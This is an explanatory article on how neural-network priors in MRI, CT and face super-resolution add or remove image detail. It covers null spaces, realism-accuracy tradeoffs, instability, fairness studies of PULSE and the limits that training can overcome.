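# How learned image priors fabricate detail in forensic, medical and scientific imaging

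## Why measurements must be completed to make an image

A camera, medical scanner or telescope records numbers, and software calculates from them what the scene or body looked like. Often the numbers are too few or too noisy to determine the image fully. A distant face may cover only a few of a security camera's pixels. A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan takes so long that patients move and blur the image, so hospitals often collect only part of the data. Doctors want to limit the radiation dose in computed tomography (CT), which builds a cross-section of the body from X-rays taken at many angles, but a lower dose means fewer or noisier measurements.

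Since the mid-2010s, engineers have increasingly used neural networks to make up for missing measurements. The networks are trained on large numbers of images and supply what such images usually contain. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved one such product for hospital CT, GE's TrueFidelity, in April 2019. Networks often produce cleaner, sharper images than older software could from the same data. But these images can also include false structure or omit real structure, errors that researchers call hallucinations.

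### The forward model and its null space

An equation known as the forward model describes the step from scene to data:

y = Ax + e

Here x is the true image as a list of pixel values, A is a matrix representing the instrument's physics, e is noise, and y is the list of measurements. The inverse problem is to recover x from y.

Suppose a sensor is too coarse to separate two neighbouring pixels and records only their average, without noise. If the reading is 20, the true pair could be (10, 30), (20, 20) or (0, 40), and no processing of that reading alone can determine which. Adding any amount to the left pixel and subtracting the same amount from the right leaves the reading unchanged. The direction of this change, (1, −1), lies in the null space of A, which is the set of changes to an image that leave its noise-free measurements the same.

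Real images have the same problem on a larger scale. In fourfold super-resolution, software has to produce an image with four times as many pixels along each side. A common forward model averages each block of four by four pixels into one value, which *Diffusion Models, Image Super-Resolution And Everything* (2024) writes as a row of equal weights. Fifteen independent ways of changing the sixteen pixels in a block leave that average the same. Morotti, Evangelista and Loli Piccolomini (2026) tested this case in *Consecutive Posterior Fusion for Diffusive Recovery of Unobservable Image Structures*, using chest images of 256 by 256 pixels. Each image has 65,536 unknowns and 4,096 measurements, so the null space has 61,440 dimensions, nearly 94 per cent of the total.

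Even a scan with more measurements than pixels may not determine the whole image. A simulated CT scan with 180 angles and 512 detector elements yields 92,160 readings, well over the number of pixels, but many of the rays miss the imaged area. Morotti and colleagues estimate that about 58,700 of the readings, roughly (4/π) × 256 × 180, are useful, so they expect part of the image to remain invisible.

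Noise leaves even more of the image undetermined. If the two-pixel sensor had a second channel that recorded one hundredth of the difference between the pixels, left minus right, then without noise its readings would determine both pixels, since (10, 30) gives −0.2 and (0, 40) gives −0.4. With noise of size 1, nobody could tell those readings apart. *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses a generalised null space, which includes directions that an instrument registers too weakly for anyone to recover them stably.

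An image is data-consistent if applying the forward model to it reproduces the measurements to within the noise. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) defines the feasible set as all the realistic images that could have produced a given measurement. If a reading of 20 is the average of two pixels, and brightness cannot fall below zero, the feasible set runs from (0, 40) to (40, 0), and the reading gives no reason to prefer any one pair.

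### What a prior adds

To output a single image, then, software needs an assumption about what images look like. This assumption is the prior. The usual recipe looks for the x that makes the following sum as small as possible:

‖Ax − y‖² + λR(x)

The first term measures the misfit to the data. R(x) is large for images that conflict with the prior, and λ sets how much that conflict counts. *Deep Learning Techniques for Inverse Problems in Imaging* (Ongie, Jalal and colleagues, 2020) explains that when there are more unknowns than measurements, the procedure amounts to picking the most likely image under the prior from the infinitely many that fit the data.

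For decades researchers wrote R by hand, using crude priors whose assumptions are easy to state. A smoothness prior penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, so it turns the reading of 20 into (20, 20). A sparsity prior favours images with few non-zero values, such as a dark sky with a few stars. It gives either (0, 40) or (40, 0), with no basis for choosing between them. In MRI, sparsity priors usually apply to wavelet coefficients rather than pixels. These coefficients describe an image as a sum of small ripples of different sizes and positions.

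A learned prior comes from training images instead. If a network has trained on thousands of pairs in which the right pixel was about three times as bright as the left, it will tend to turn a measurement of 20 into (10, 30). This estimate will be close to the truth when new scenes resemble the training images, and much less reliable when they do not. Either way, (10, 30) fits the measurement no better than (20, 20) does. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025), a paper by FDA staff, makes the general point that a prior can help an observer read an image, but no processing recovers diagnostic detail that the device failed to measure.

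### Denoising, super-resolution and reconstruction

How much the prior has to supply depends on the task. In denoising, A is the identity matrix, so every pixel has its own measurement, the null space contains only the zero vector, and y differs from x only by noise. A prior is still needed to decide whether a faint dot is noise or a small object. Super-resolution starts from an image with too few pixels, so most of the fine detail in the output has no measurement of its own.

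Reconstruction starts from raw sensor data that do not look like an image. A CT scanner records how strongly the body absorbs X-rays along many lines. An MRI scanner records samples of the image's Fourier transform, which are the strengths of the wave patterns that add up to the image. The null space generally has a more complicated shape in reconstruction than in super-resolution, where false structure is largely confined to fine detail. Bhadra and colleagues warn that false structure in reconstruction may not be confined in this way.

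How well A is known also varies. The physics of a scanner is mostly well understood, though A can become inaccurate if the patient moves. If a blurred photograph comes from an unknown source, the software may have to estimate the blur as well as the picture.

### The families of method

The simplest family is regression networks, which engineers train on pairs of measurements and target images. A common choice is the U-Net, a network that shrinks an image in stages to capture wider context, then enlarges it again to restore detail. The software first makes a rough image, for example by filling in the missing MRI samples with zeros, and the network cleans it up in one pass. Training reduces the average difference between the network's output and the target images, which favours a compromise where several answers are possible. If the target were (0, 40) in half the training cases and (40, 0)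 in the other half, the output with the smallest average squared error would be (20, 20), a blur. The single pass does not guarantee that the result is data-consistent.

Unrolled networks build the forward model into the calculation. They take a fixed number of steps from an older iterative algorithm and put a network into each. Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction*, give the step of one early design, the variational network:

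xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηₜAᴴ(Axₜ − y) + CNNₜ(xₜ)

The middle term compares the measurements the current image would have produced with the real ones and shifts the image to reduce the mismatch. The last term is the network's correction. *Self-Supervised Learning from Noisy and Incomplete Data* (2026) reports that unrolled networks tend to perform better than single-pass ones, and Heckel and colleagues count them among the best for MRI. The repeated comparison with the data restrains the network only in the measured part of the image. In the two-pixel case, the mismatch is zero for every pair that averages to 20, so the comparison does not affect which of those pairs the network produces.

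A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of networks trained in competition. The generator makes images, the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones, and training pushes the generator towards images that the discriminator cannot pick out. If real scenes always have one bright pixel and one dark one, the discriminator can pick out a compromise such as (20, 20), so the generator learns to produce one sharp answer, whether or not it is the true one. *DeepInverse* (Tachella, Terris and colleagues, 2025), which describes a software library for inverse problems, sets out two ways of using such a generator. Engineers can feed it the measurements and a random code, so that different codes give different reconstructions. Or they can train it on images alone and later search for the code whose image best fits y.

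Diffusion models learn to remove noise that engineers have added to images, at every level from faint to total. Such a model can produce a new image by starting from pure random noise and removing it gradually. To solve an inverse problem, the software alternates between a prior step, in which the network proposes a clean image, and a measurement step, which brings the proposal closer to agreement with y. *Zero-Shot Image Restoration Using Denoising Diffusion Null-Space Model* (2022) splits every image into a measured part and a null-space part. Suppose the measured average of two pixels is 20 and the network proposes (12, 36), whose average is 24. The method keeps the difference between the pixels and replaces their average with 20, which gives (8, 32). It then adds back slightly less noise than before and repeats; Morotti and colleagues use 20 such rounds. With noise-free data, the final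 image agrees with the measurement exactly, and its entire null-space part comes from the network. Other diffusion methods move the image towards agreement with the data without enforcing an exact match. A new random start usually gives a different image. Drawing several plausible images in proportion to their probability is called posterior sampling, and the spread among them gives some indication of what the data did not determine.

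### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is realistic but false image content that the method creates by adding, removing or altering a structure. *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands* counts both the addition and removal of realistic-looking detail, and Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *VHA*, also include alteration. Other definitions differ, sometimes enough that the same image contains a hallucination under one definition but not under another.

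Most definitions of hallucination exclude some errors. Jin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates*, exclude blur, missing texture and small pixel errors, and reserve the term for content that looks meaningful. *Hallucination Score* (2025) also points out that a blurry output can be poor without containing a hallucination. Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging*, define the term much more narrowly, as fabricated abnormalities and artifacts. If a network replaces a real lesion with normal tissue, they call that an "illusion". Under their definition, a method that erased every tumour would have a hallucination count of zero, which is a good reason to prefer the wider definition when a diagnosis or a conviction may depend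 on the image.

Sources also disagree about whether a network has to be involved. Bhadra and colleagues apply the term to false structure that comes from any inaccurate prior, including handwritten ones. *Artifacts in photoacoustic imaging* restricts it to what a learned component generates.

Researchers disagree more sharply about whether a false detail must look realistic to count as a hallucination. Granstedt and colleagues define a hallucination as a plausible error, and plausibility depends on the observer, so a false detail that deceives a layman may be an obvious mistake to a radiologist. Iagaru and colleagues require mathematically that the image with the false detail belong to the set of realistic images. *Hallucination Score* uses nearly the opposite criterion. Content that differs from the reference image (the full-quality image that serves as the truth in a test) counts to the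 extent that viewers can recognise it as anomalous, as with garbled lettering or a distorted face. Jin and colleagues include both kinds, calling visible artifacts Type I and plausible but false details Type II. Type II is more troublesome in evidence, because closer inspection of the output may not expose it.

*HalluGen* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025) sorts hallucinations by data consistency instead. If the true pair is (10, 30), the reading is their average, 20. An output of (10, 50) is an "intrinsic" hallucination because its average, 30, contradicts the reading. An output of (0, 40) is "extrinsic" because it matches the reading but is still false. Running the forward model on the output reveals an intrinsic error, but detecting an extrinsic one requires the true image or knowledge from elsewhere.

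No single limit on fabricated detail seems workable for all uses. Iagaru and colleagues hold that the limit depends on what each application can accept, since a feature may be unfit for quantitative analysis and still help with a diagnosis. Granstedt and colleagues separate impactful hallucinations from benign ones, but warn that a benign one can become impactful if someone later relies on the image for a different decision.

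People also disagree when they mark actual images. Kim and colleagues had two experts mark the hallucinated regions in 50 images. The experts' agreement was 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The customary minimum is 0.60. Two people are a small sample, but the result is a reason to be cautious about any hallucination rate based on one reader's marks.

Medical images contained errors before neural networks were used to make them, and most of the older kinds are easier to deal with. *Two Deep Image Reconstructions for a 320-Row CT* attributes streaks in CT images to incomplete projections and to dense regions, such as the shoulders, that let too few X-rays through. MRI images can show ringing, a set of ripples beside sharp edges, or aliasing, in which parts of the body appear in the wrong place. *Radon-Guided Wavelet-Domain Attention U-Net for Periodic Artifact Suppression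 in Brain MRI* traces both to data that the scanner cut short or sampled too thinly. Experts usually recognise these artifacts, which have a characteristic look and a known physical cause. A radiologist who suspects that a smoothing filter has blurred a lesion can switch the filter off and look again. But Granstedt and colleagues observe that it may be impossible to find all hallucinated features without a reference image.

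When a model generates a picture from random noise or a text prompt, no sensor has recorded a measurement y, so there is no x for the picture to match. A synthetic photograph of a retina can still be anatomically wrong, for example by showing several optic discs when an eye has only one, but it does not misrepresent a particular patient's eye.

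## Why a learned prior adds false structure and removes true structure

Suppose that 1 per cent of patients have a small lesion with a contrast of 100 against the surrounding tissue. Suppose also that the lesion lies in the scanner's null space, so the measurements are the same with or without it, and that nothing else in the scan indicates whether it is there. The software still has to assign a value to that spot, and the value depends on what it was trained to do.

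To train a regression network for MRI, engineers usually discard part of the data from old, complete scans and have the network restore the full image with the smallest squared error, as Oscanoa, Middione and colleagues (2023) explain in *Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction for Cardiac MRI*. For the lesion, the network can do no better than give every patient the same contrast, c. Its mean squared error is then

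0.01 × (100 − c)² + 0.99 × c²

The average squared error reaches its minimum of 99 at c = 1, the average contrast over all patients. A contrast of 1 is too faint to notice, so the network has removed the lesion from every patient who had one. More training of the same kind would not bring it back, because no other output has a lower average error.

Changing the penalty does not help either. If engineers minimise the absolute difference instead of the squared one, the best output is the median contrast, which is 0. Picking the single most probable image also gives 0. Blau and Michaeli (2017) show a similar effect in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, using pictures made of 100 small squares. Each square was blank with a probability of about 1/11 and otherwise held one of 54,000 handwritten digits. They added noise and then removed it by two ideal rules. Averaging over the possible digits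 gave blurs. Picking the most probable image gave more blank squares as the noise rose, because a blank was much more probable beforehand than any one digit.

A posterior sampler avoids both the blur and the permanent blank. It draws a lesion at full contrast in 1 per cent of scans, which matches the true rate, but the scans where it draws one are unrelated to which patients have one. Among 10,000 patients, 100 have the lesion and the sampler draws about 100 lesions, but on average only one patient is in both groups. So about 99 of the drawn lesions are false, and about 99 of the real ones are missing. Each of these 198 mistakes adds 100², or 10,000, to the total squared error, so the average squared error per patient is 198.

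### Why realism costs accuracy

The sampler's mean squared error is exactly twice the smallest possible. The measurements contain no information about the lesion, so the true contrast and the drawn contrast are independent draws from the same distribution. Each has a variance of 99, so their difference has a variance of 198.

Blau and Michaeli proved that realism and accuracy conflict in this way for image restoration generally. They place each method on two scales. Distortion is the average difference between a method's outputs and the true images. Perceptual quality is how closely the outputs as a group resemble real images as a group, whether or not each output matches its own original. To measure it, imagine an ideal observer who sees one image and has to decide whether it is real or comes from the method. The observer is right with probability

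½ + ½d

where d is the total variation distance between the two groups. It is 0 if they contain the same images in the same proportions and 1 if they have no image in common. No real patient has a contrast of 1, so the observer always recognises the output of the error-minimising network. With the sampler, the observer might as well toss a coin.

| Contrast shown at the lesion's position | Mean squared error | Real lesions shown, out of 100 | False lesions among 9,900 healthy patients | Ideal observer's success |
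|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for everyone (smallest squared error) | 99 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0 for everyone (most probable image) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50.5% |
| 100 for a random 1%, otherwise 0 (posterior sampler) | 198 | about 1 | about 99 | 50% |

Blau and Michaeli showed that no method can pass a certain boundary on these two scales. A method on the boundary can come closer to the truth only if its outputs become easier to tell from real images. This holds for every measure of distortion, so engineers cannot avoid this tradeoff by inventing a better error score. For squared error, however, Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024) note in *Looks Too Good To Be True* that perfect realism requires at most twice the smallest possible error, an increase of 3 decibels. The lesion example reaches this limit because the measurements provide no information. When the measurements determine most of the picture,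 the smallest error is already low, so doubling it matters less.

The method that shows every patient as healthy scores well on both accuracy and realism. Its error is only 1 above the minimum, and even an ideal observer can hardly tell its outputs from real images, because 99 per cent of real patients also look healthy. A rare lesion has little effect on scores averaged over many patients.

Cohen and colleagues restate the conflict in terms of uncertainty, which they measure by entropy power:

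N(X|Y) = (1/2πe) × exp(2h(X|Y)/d)

Here h(X|Y) is the entropy of the true image X once the measurements Y are known, and d is now the number of pixels. For a single pixel with a bell-shaped distribution, entropy power equals variance. Cohen and colleagues call N(X|Y) the inherent uncertainty of the problem, and no method's errors can have a lower entropy power. They prove that the errors' entropy power must be at least η times the inherent uncertainty, where η rises from 1 to 2 as the outputs approach perfect realism. It reaches 2 because a perfectly realistic output is, given the measurements, an independent draw from the same distribution as the truth, and the entropy power of a difference between independent quantities is at least the sum of their own. If a pixel's value and the noise added by the scanner both have bell-shaped distributions with variance 1, the inherent uncertainty is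 0.5, and perfect realism raises the minimum entropy power of the errors to 1. For unbiased methods, the mean squared error per pixel cannot be lower than the errors' entropy power, so this result also implies a conflict between realism and low squared error.

The value of η also depends on the size of the image. If the outputs may differ from real images by a divergence of up to 1 (another measure of the distance between distributions), η is at least 1.11 for two pixels and 1.75 for a hundred. Cohen and colleagues conclude that small gains in realism carry a larger penalty in large images. But part of the increase comes from using total divergence, which adds up over independent pixels, so a limit of 1 is stricter for a hundred pixels than for two.

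Cohen and colleagues also compared super-resolution methods, including regression networks, GANs and diffusion models, on photographs shrunk fourfold. No method combined low uncertainty with high scores for visual quality. Diffusion models that filled in missing parts of pictures showed the same pattern. These results fit the theorem but do not test it exactly, because nobody can reliably compute the entropy of whole images and they had to use an upper bound. They also treated hallucination and uncertainty as the same thing and did not count false objects.

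### When new patients differ from the training images

So far the network's prior has been correct, because 1 per cent of its patients had the lesion. Now suppose the software is used at a specialist clinic where 20 per cent of patients have it. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the images a network was trained on and those it is used on. The error-minimising network still shows a contrast of 1, and its mean squared error is now 1,961. Retraining on the clinic's patients would change the output to 20 and lower the error to 1,600, but the image would still be the same for everyone. Without retraining, the sampler would draw lesions in about 100 of 10,000 patients, of whom about 20 would have one, and it would miss about 1,980 of the 2,000 real lesions.

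A wrong prior also distorts how the network responds to weak evidence. Suppose the scanner sometimes picks up a faint signal that is ten times as likely in a patient with the lesion as in one without. This signal raises the probability of a lesion from 1 to about 9 per cent among the original patients, and from 20 to about 71 per cent at the clinic. A network trained on the original patients would respond to the signal with a contrast of 9 instead of the 71 appropriate for the clinic's patients, so a lesion that is probably there would appear only faintly.

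The scanner and its settings can change too. With standard methods, collecting more samples makes images more accurate. *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction and the potential costs of AI* (Antun, Renna and colleagues, 2020) found that this was not always true with a network, according to *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020). The network had learned to fill in one pattern of missing data, but not a different pattern, even when less data was missing. Other researchers have since tried retraining networks for the new pattern, or training them on many patterns from the start.

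Training data can also differ from every real scan. Raw MRI data are hard to obtain, so some engineers simulate them from finished hospital images, which lack some of the information a scanner records. Oscanoa and colleagues warn that this has produced overly optimistic results. A network can look accurate on simulated data and do worse on a real scanner.

### Limits that hold for any method

Gottschling and colleagues, whose paper appeared in *SIAM Review* in 2025, asked what limits apply to every reconstruction method, learned or not. Take an image x and a detail x_det that leaves almost no trace in the measurements, so that ‖A x_det‖ is at most some small number δ. Suppose a method Ψ reconstructs the image with the detail, x + x_det, to within δ. Suppose also that the method is stable, meaning that a change in the measurements changes the output by at most L times as much. Then for any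 noise e no larger than δ, the image without the detail comes out as

Ψ(Ax + e) = x + x_det + z, where ‖z‖ ≤ (1 + 2L)δ

The method has added the detail to an image that lacks it. The measurements of x and x + x_det differ by at most 2δ, so the two outputs differ by at most 2Lδ. The output for x + x_det is within δ of x + x_det itself, so the output for x is within (2L + 1)δ of x + x_det. If δ is 0.1 and L is 5, the output for a healthy patient is within 1.1 of the image with the lesion. A stable method therefore has to miss the lesion in one patient to avoid adding it to the other.

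Gottschling and colleagues demonstrated this by inserting two details into a brain image. One was a Mickey Mouse figure in the null space of a fivefold-accelerated MRI scan, so it left no trace in the measurements. The other was a thumb, which left a clear trace. They trained a network to reproduce the image with both details, then gave it measurements of the brain with neither. The network drew Mickey Mouse but not the thumb. They built the example to make the mechanism visible, and it doesn't show how often real anatomy transfers this way. But the null space of a fourfold-accelerated scan makes up three quarters of the image's dimensions, which leaves plenty of room for such transfers.

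Another theorem by Gottschling and colleagues covers methods that do well on a whole set of training images. For any such method, there are infinitely many larger collections, each containing the training images, in which the method adds a false detail to nearly every new image. The theorem still applies if the known images include the test set, so the problem differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a network does well on its training images and badly on test images. The larger collections are mathematical constructions, and the proof does not show that real brain scans form one of them. But the theorem does show that good scores alone cannot guarantee that a method will not hallucinate. Gottschling and colleagues also prove that, with enough information about a collection, an algorithm can compute networks that do not hallucinate on it.

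Iagaru and colleagues then defined this error, which they call detail transfer, and bounded its size. In their definition, a method hallucinates a detail x_det of size η on a true image x if three conditions hold. First, x + x_det is itself a realistic image. Second, for every noise pattern in some chosen set, the output is within η of x + x_det and at least η away from x. Third, for at least one of those patterns, the output includes x + x_det exactly.

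Their bounds use the worst-case kernel size, which is the largest difference between two realistic images that could have produced the same measurements, allowing for noise. In the lesion example it is 100. If a method's outputs are always realistic and consistent with the measurements, it cannot transfer a detail larger than this, because the true image meets the same two conditions. No method can keep its largest error below half the kernel size. In this example, an output of 50 would be wrong by 50 for every patient, and any other single output would be wrong by more than 50 for either the healthy patients or the ill ones.

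The same reasoning makes some hallucinations inevitable. Suppose the two most different images in a feasible set are 100 apart, and a method returns one realistic, data-consistent image z. At least one image in the set must be 50 or more away from z, because two images that were each less than 50 from z could not be 100 apart. If that distant image is the true one, z is a hallucination. Iagaru and colleagues prove that this happens for every η below half the width of the feasible set. Their proof covers data-consistent methods whose outputs for the same measurements are close together, and methods that respond too little to changes in the measurements. They call these hallucinations small, meaning small relative to the feasible set, but in the lesion example the false or missing detail is the whole lesion.

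The theorem does not apply to some methods that still fail to find the lesion. It excludes the error-minimising network because a contrast of 1 is not realistic. It also excludes a sampler that returns many images for each patient, some with the lesion and some without, because the sampler's outputs are far apart. Such a set of images is less misleading than a single definite image, but it still gives the doctor only the 1 per cent probability of a lesion that was known before the scan. The theorem also does not establish how often a method will be wrong. A method that shows everyone as healthy satisfies the theorem by being wrong about one patient in a hundred.

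### Handwritten digits with more and more noise

The noisier a measurement is, the more images are consistent with it. Iagaru and colleagues tested the effect of noise on 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They blurred and shrank the images, then trained the same super-resolution network three times, at noise levels of 0, 0.3 and 0.6. They left the digits 1, 3 and 4 out of the training images. They then looked through the outputs for 100 test images and counted the hallucinations.

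The network trained without noise showed no errors and reproduced even digits it had never seen. With training noise at a level of 0.3, some digits came out wrong. At 0.6, the errors were more numerous and worse, such as a 4 that became a 9. Every output from the two networks trained with noise was consistent with the measured data.

The noise was weak compared with the images. But the most similar pairs of shrunken digits differed by only 0.2 to 0.4, so noise of 0.3 could make one digit's measurements look like another's. Without noise, no two digits in the collection had the same measurements, so the kernel size was zero, and the network could learn to reverse the shrinking even for unfamiliar shapes. The distribution shift therefore did no visible harm as long as the measurements determined the answer. However, all three networks were trained without the same digits, so we can't tell from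 the experiment how many of the errors at 0.6 a complete training set would have prevented. The counts also depend on visual judgement, and Iagaru and colleagues called some of the cases ambiguous.

The false digits persisted when the noise changed. Iagaru and colleagues computed the measurements that the false 9 would have produced, added 50 noise patterns to them one at a time, and ran the network on each noisy version. Every output was closer to the 9 than to the true 4. An analyst who repeated a noisy measurement and got the same picture would have little reason to suspect it.

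### What data consistency can exclude

Data consistency does exclude some false details. If the truth and the output both reproduce the measurements to within a noise level ε, their noise-free measurements can differ by at most 2ε. Iagaru and colleagues prove that a data-consistent method can therefore hallucinate only details that change the noise-free measurements by at most 2ε, and they build a checking method on this property. In the brain example, requiring consistency could exclude a false thumb but not a false Mickey Mouse. This requirement doesn't help with the lesion, because contrasts of 0 and 100 both reproduce the measurements exactly.

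Requiring an image to match the measurements more closely than the noise allows can even create false structure. In the two-pixel sensor, the second channel records one hundredth of the difference between the pixels. If noise adds 1 to that reading, an image that matches it exactly must show a difference 100 greater than the one in the scene.

### Instability, and the dispute about it

The second channel is an example of instability, in which a small change in the measurements causes a large change in the image. A method can hallucinate without being unstable, since the result on transferred details assumed a stable method. But training a network to be very accurate can make it unstable as well. Gottschling and colleagues consider two images, x and x′, whose measurements differ by no more than η. If a method reconstructs both to within η, then some small change in the measurements must change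 its output by at least

(‖x − x′‖ − 2η) / η

times as much. For a lesion of contrast 100 and an η of 1, this factor is 98. If η is 0.1, it is 998. A network that can detect a lesion from such a faint trace will also react to noise of the same size.

Very realistic output causes a similar problem. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof by Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad that if a network gives one fixed output for each set of measurements, its sensitivity to small changes in those measurements grows without limit as it approaches perfect realism. In the lesion example, such a network has to draw the lesion in 1 per cent of scans, and only irrelevant variations in the measurements can determine which ones.

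In 2020, Antun and colleagues published one of the first tests of reconstruction networks for instability. They searched for the small change to the measurements that would damage the image most. They also introduced a now-common test in which researchers add a small detail unlike anything in the training images and check whether it appears in the reconstruction.

Darestani and colleagues ran comparable tests on older methods with handwritten sparsity priors and found them sensitive too, both to worst-case changes and to distribution shift. By contrast, Gottschling and colleagues show that sparsity methods typically avoid the transferred details and the instability if no two sparse images have nearly the same measurements. That condition can fail when a scan collects very little data, and they mention a suggestion that the high acceleration in Darestani's tests may have contributed to the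 instability. Genzel, Macdonald and März, however, found neural networks resilient to worst-case changes. Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) judge in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* that most of the literature favours the older methods but that researchers have reached no consensus.

Their experiments show how precisely an attacker can choose the false detail. They tested two kinds of network, a U-Net and a variational network, on knee and brain scans from the public fastMRI collection. For each scan, they searched for a tiny change to the raw data that would make the network add a short white line to the middle of the image and leave the rest unchanged. Images computed directly from the altered data, without a network, differed from the originals by only 1 to 2 per cent, but the networks' images changed much more. On the structural similarity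 index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images, the U-Net's brain images before and after the change scored 0.68 on average. This suggests damage well beyond the line, which covers little of the image. The variational network's brain images scored 0.98.

Buğday and colleagues calculated each change in their experiment to do a particular kind of damage. Ordinary noise is very unlikely to take the same form, so the experiment does not establish their conclusion that noise alone could easily cause hallucinations in practice. Gottschling and colleagues prove that random noise can cause hallucinations with a probability above zero. That probability could still be tiny, although they describe such events as "not rare", and the version of their theorem with a high probability requires noise with a specially chosen average. However, they also show an MRI network that removed a real feature when they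 added ordinary random noise with an average of zero, so the danger is more than theoretical. Neither paper establishes how often this happens in hospitals.

### What better training can cure

Engineers can make networks less sensitive by adding noise to the training data. Gottschling and colleagues compared networks trained with no noise, moderate noise and heavy noise, and found that more noise made them more stable but less accurate. Iagaru and colleagues point out that extra stability does not prevent hallucinations, because their theorem shows that hallucinations are also inevitable when a method hardly responds to the measurements. Adding noise in training can still help if it makes a network less confident and its output less sharp.

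Training a network on data from the clinic's own patients, several scanners and many sampling patterns can correct a wrong prior. Engineers can also build in data consistency to remove false details that conflict with the measurements. Neither method lets the network identify which patients have a lesion that the scanner did not register.

Iagaru and colleagues propose reducing the kernel size by improving the measurements or by curating the training images. But curation can reduce the calculated risk without reducing the real one. If engineers removed every image with a lesion from the set they regard as realistic, the kernel size in the example would fall to zero, but one patient in a hundred would still have the lesion and the network would miss it every time.

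An extra measurement can reveal which patients have the lesion. Suppose the hospital scans for a little longer and obtains one more reading, equal to the lesion's contrast plus noise with a standard deviation of 20. The software shows the more probable image, so it draws a lesion when the reading is above about 68. Among the original 10,000 patients, it would miss about 6 of the 100 lesions and draw about 3 false ones. With this extra reading, training becomes useful again. At the specialist clinic, the same threshold would miss about 114 of the 2,000 lesions. Software retrained on the clinic's patients would lower the threshold to about 56 and miss about 26, but it would draw about 22 false lesions among the 8,000 healthy patients.

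## Faces and scenes altered by enhancement software

A face that covers 16 by 16 pixels of a photograph contains only 256 values in each colour channel. Enlarging it to a portrait of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels requires more than a million, so nearly all of the portrait's detail has to come from the software's prior about faces.

### How PULSE finds a face

Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020), in *PULSE*, took that prior from StyleGAN, a face generator that Nvidia had trained on photographs from Flickr. StyleGAN turns a list of 512 numbers into a realistic face, and a different list gives a different face. The PULSE program never sharpens the blurred photograph itself. It searches for an invented face that would look the same if someone shrank it:

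1. The program picks 512 random numbers, and StyleGAN generates the corresponding face at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.
2. The program shrinks this face to 16 by 16 pixels and measures how far it differs from the photograph.
3. It calculates which small changes to the numbers would reduce the difference, makes them and generates a new face.
4. After 100 such rounds, or about five seconds, it outputs the face if the remaining difference is below a set limit.

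Some lists of numbers produce images that are not faces. Nearly all random lists, treated as vectors, have a length close to √512, so the search stays on a sphere of that radius, where StyleGAN is most reliable. StyleGAN also feeds the same list into each of its 18 layers. This made it too inflexible to match the photographs, so Menon and colleagues let the lists differ between layers, with a penalty that grows as they move apart.

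The resulting face is realistic and data-consistent, but so are many others. From different random numbers, PULSE produces visibly different faces that all shrink to the same 256 pixels. In a test at a lower enlargement, 40 raters gave its faces an average of 3.60 out of 5 for quality, close to the 3.74 they gave real photographs. Yet its SSIM against the true faces was 0.55, lower than the 0.63 for bicubic enlargement, which only smooths between neighbouring pixels. In the model card published with PULSE, Menon and colleagues call it unsuitable for identification because the people it shows do not exist.

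### Why a pixelated Obama became a white man

In June 2020, Face Depixelizer, an online tool based on PULSE, turned a pixelated but recognisable picture of Barack Obama into an image of a white man, according to VICE's *This Image of a White Barack Obama Is AI's Racial Bias Problem*. The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white* (2020) reports that small pictures of Lucy Liu and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also produced white-looking faces.

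Menon and colleagues suspected that the racial imbalance came from StyleGAN's training photographs. They cite a count by Salminen and colleagues in which 72.6 per cent of StyleGAN's faces were White and 10.1 per cent Black. The generator could have worsened any imbalance in the photographs, since a GAN may not learn to produce every kind of face in its training set. The artist Mario Klingemann blamed the search instead. He told The Verge that he had obtained more non-white faces from the same generator and picture by starting his search from different points.

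Menon and colleagues then tested the search, but neither new random starts nor spheres of other sizes seemed to make a difference. PULSE found a matching face for 79.2 per cent of Black faces and 83.4 per cent of White ones, a gap they considered too small to be the main cause. These results count against Klingemann's explanation but do not refute it, because he used a different search method.

In *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of training data by training PULSE and four other methods twice, once on a set of faces that was more than 80 per cent White and once on a set with seven racial groups of about equal size. They enlarged 1,400 test faces from 16 by 16 to 128 by 128 pixels and had a classifier judge the race of each result. The classifier put PULSE's output in the wrong group for 65 per cent of faces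 with the unbalanced set and 59 per cent with the balanced set. For a diffusion method called DDRM, the error fell from 68 to 36 per cent. The balanced set was also about four times as large, which may account for some of the improvement.

The training data explained much of DDRM's error but little of PULSE's. Another of the five methods also used a StyleGAN generator but replaced the search with a trained network, and its error on balanced data was 37 per cent. This suggests that PULSE's search was part of the problem. Laszkiewicz and colleagues also tried blurred 4-by-4-pixel averages of many faces, which contain almost no information about race. Balancing the data replaced one bias with another, since PULSE then turned these images into faces that the classifier labelled almost exclusively Southeast Asian or Latino, and never White.

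### What later restorers changed

Newer restorers accept photographs with unknown mixtures of blur, noise and compression, and most no longer run a separate search for each picture. GFPGAN uses a GAN, while CodeFormer, from 2022, rebuilds a face from a stored "codebook" of facial features learned from sharp photographs. More recent programs use diffusion models, and the leading ones now adapt large general-purpose image generators, as Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Second Challenge on Real-World Face Restoration at NTIRE 2026*.

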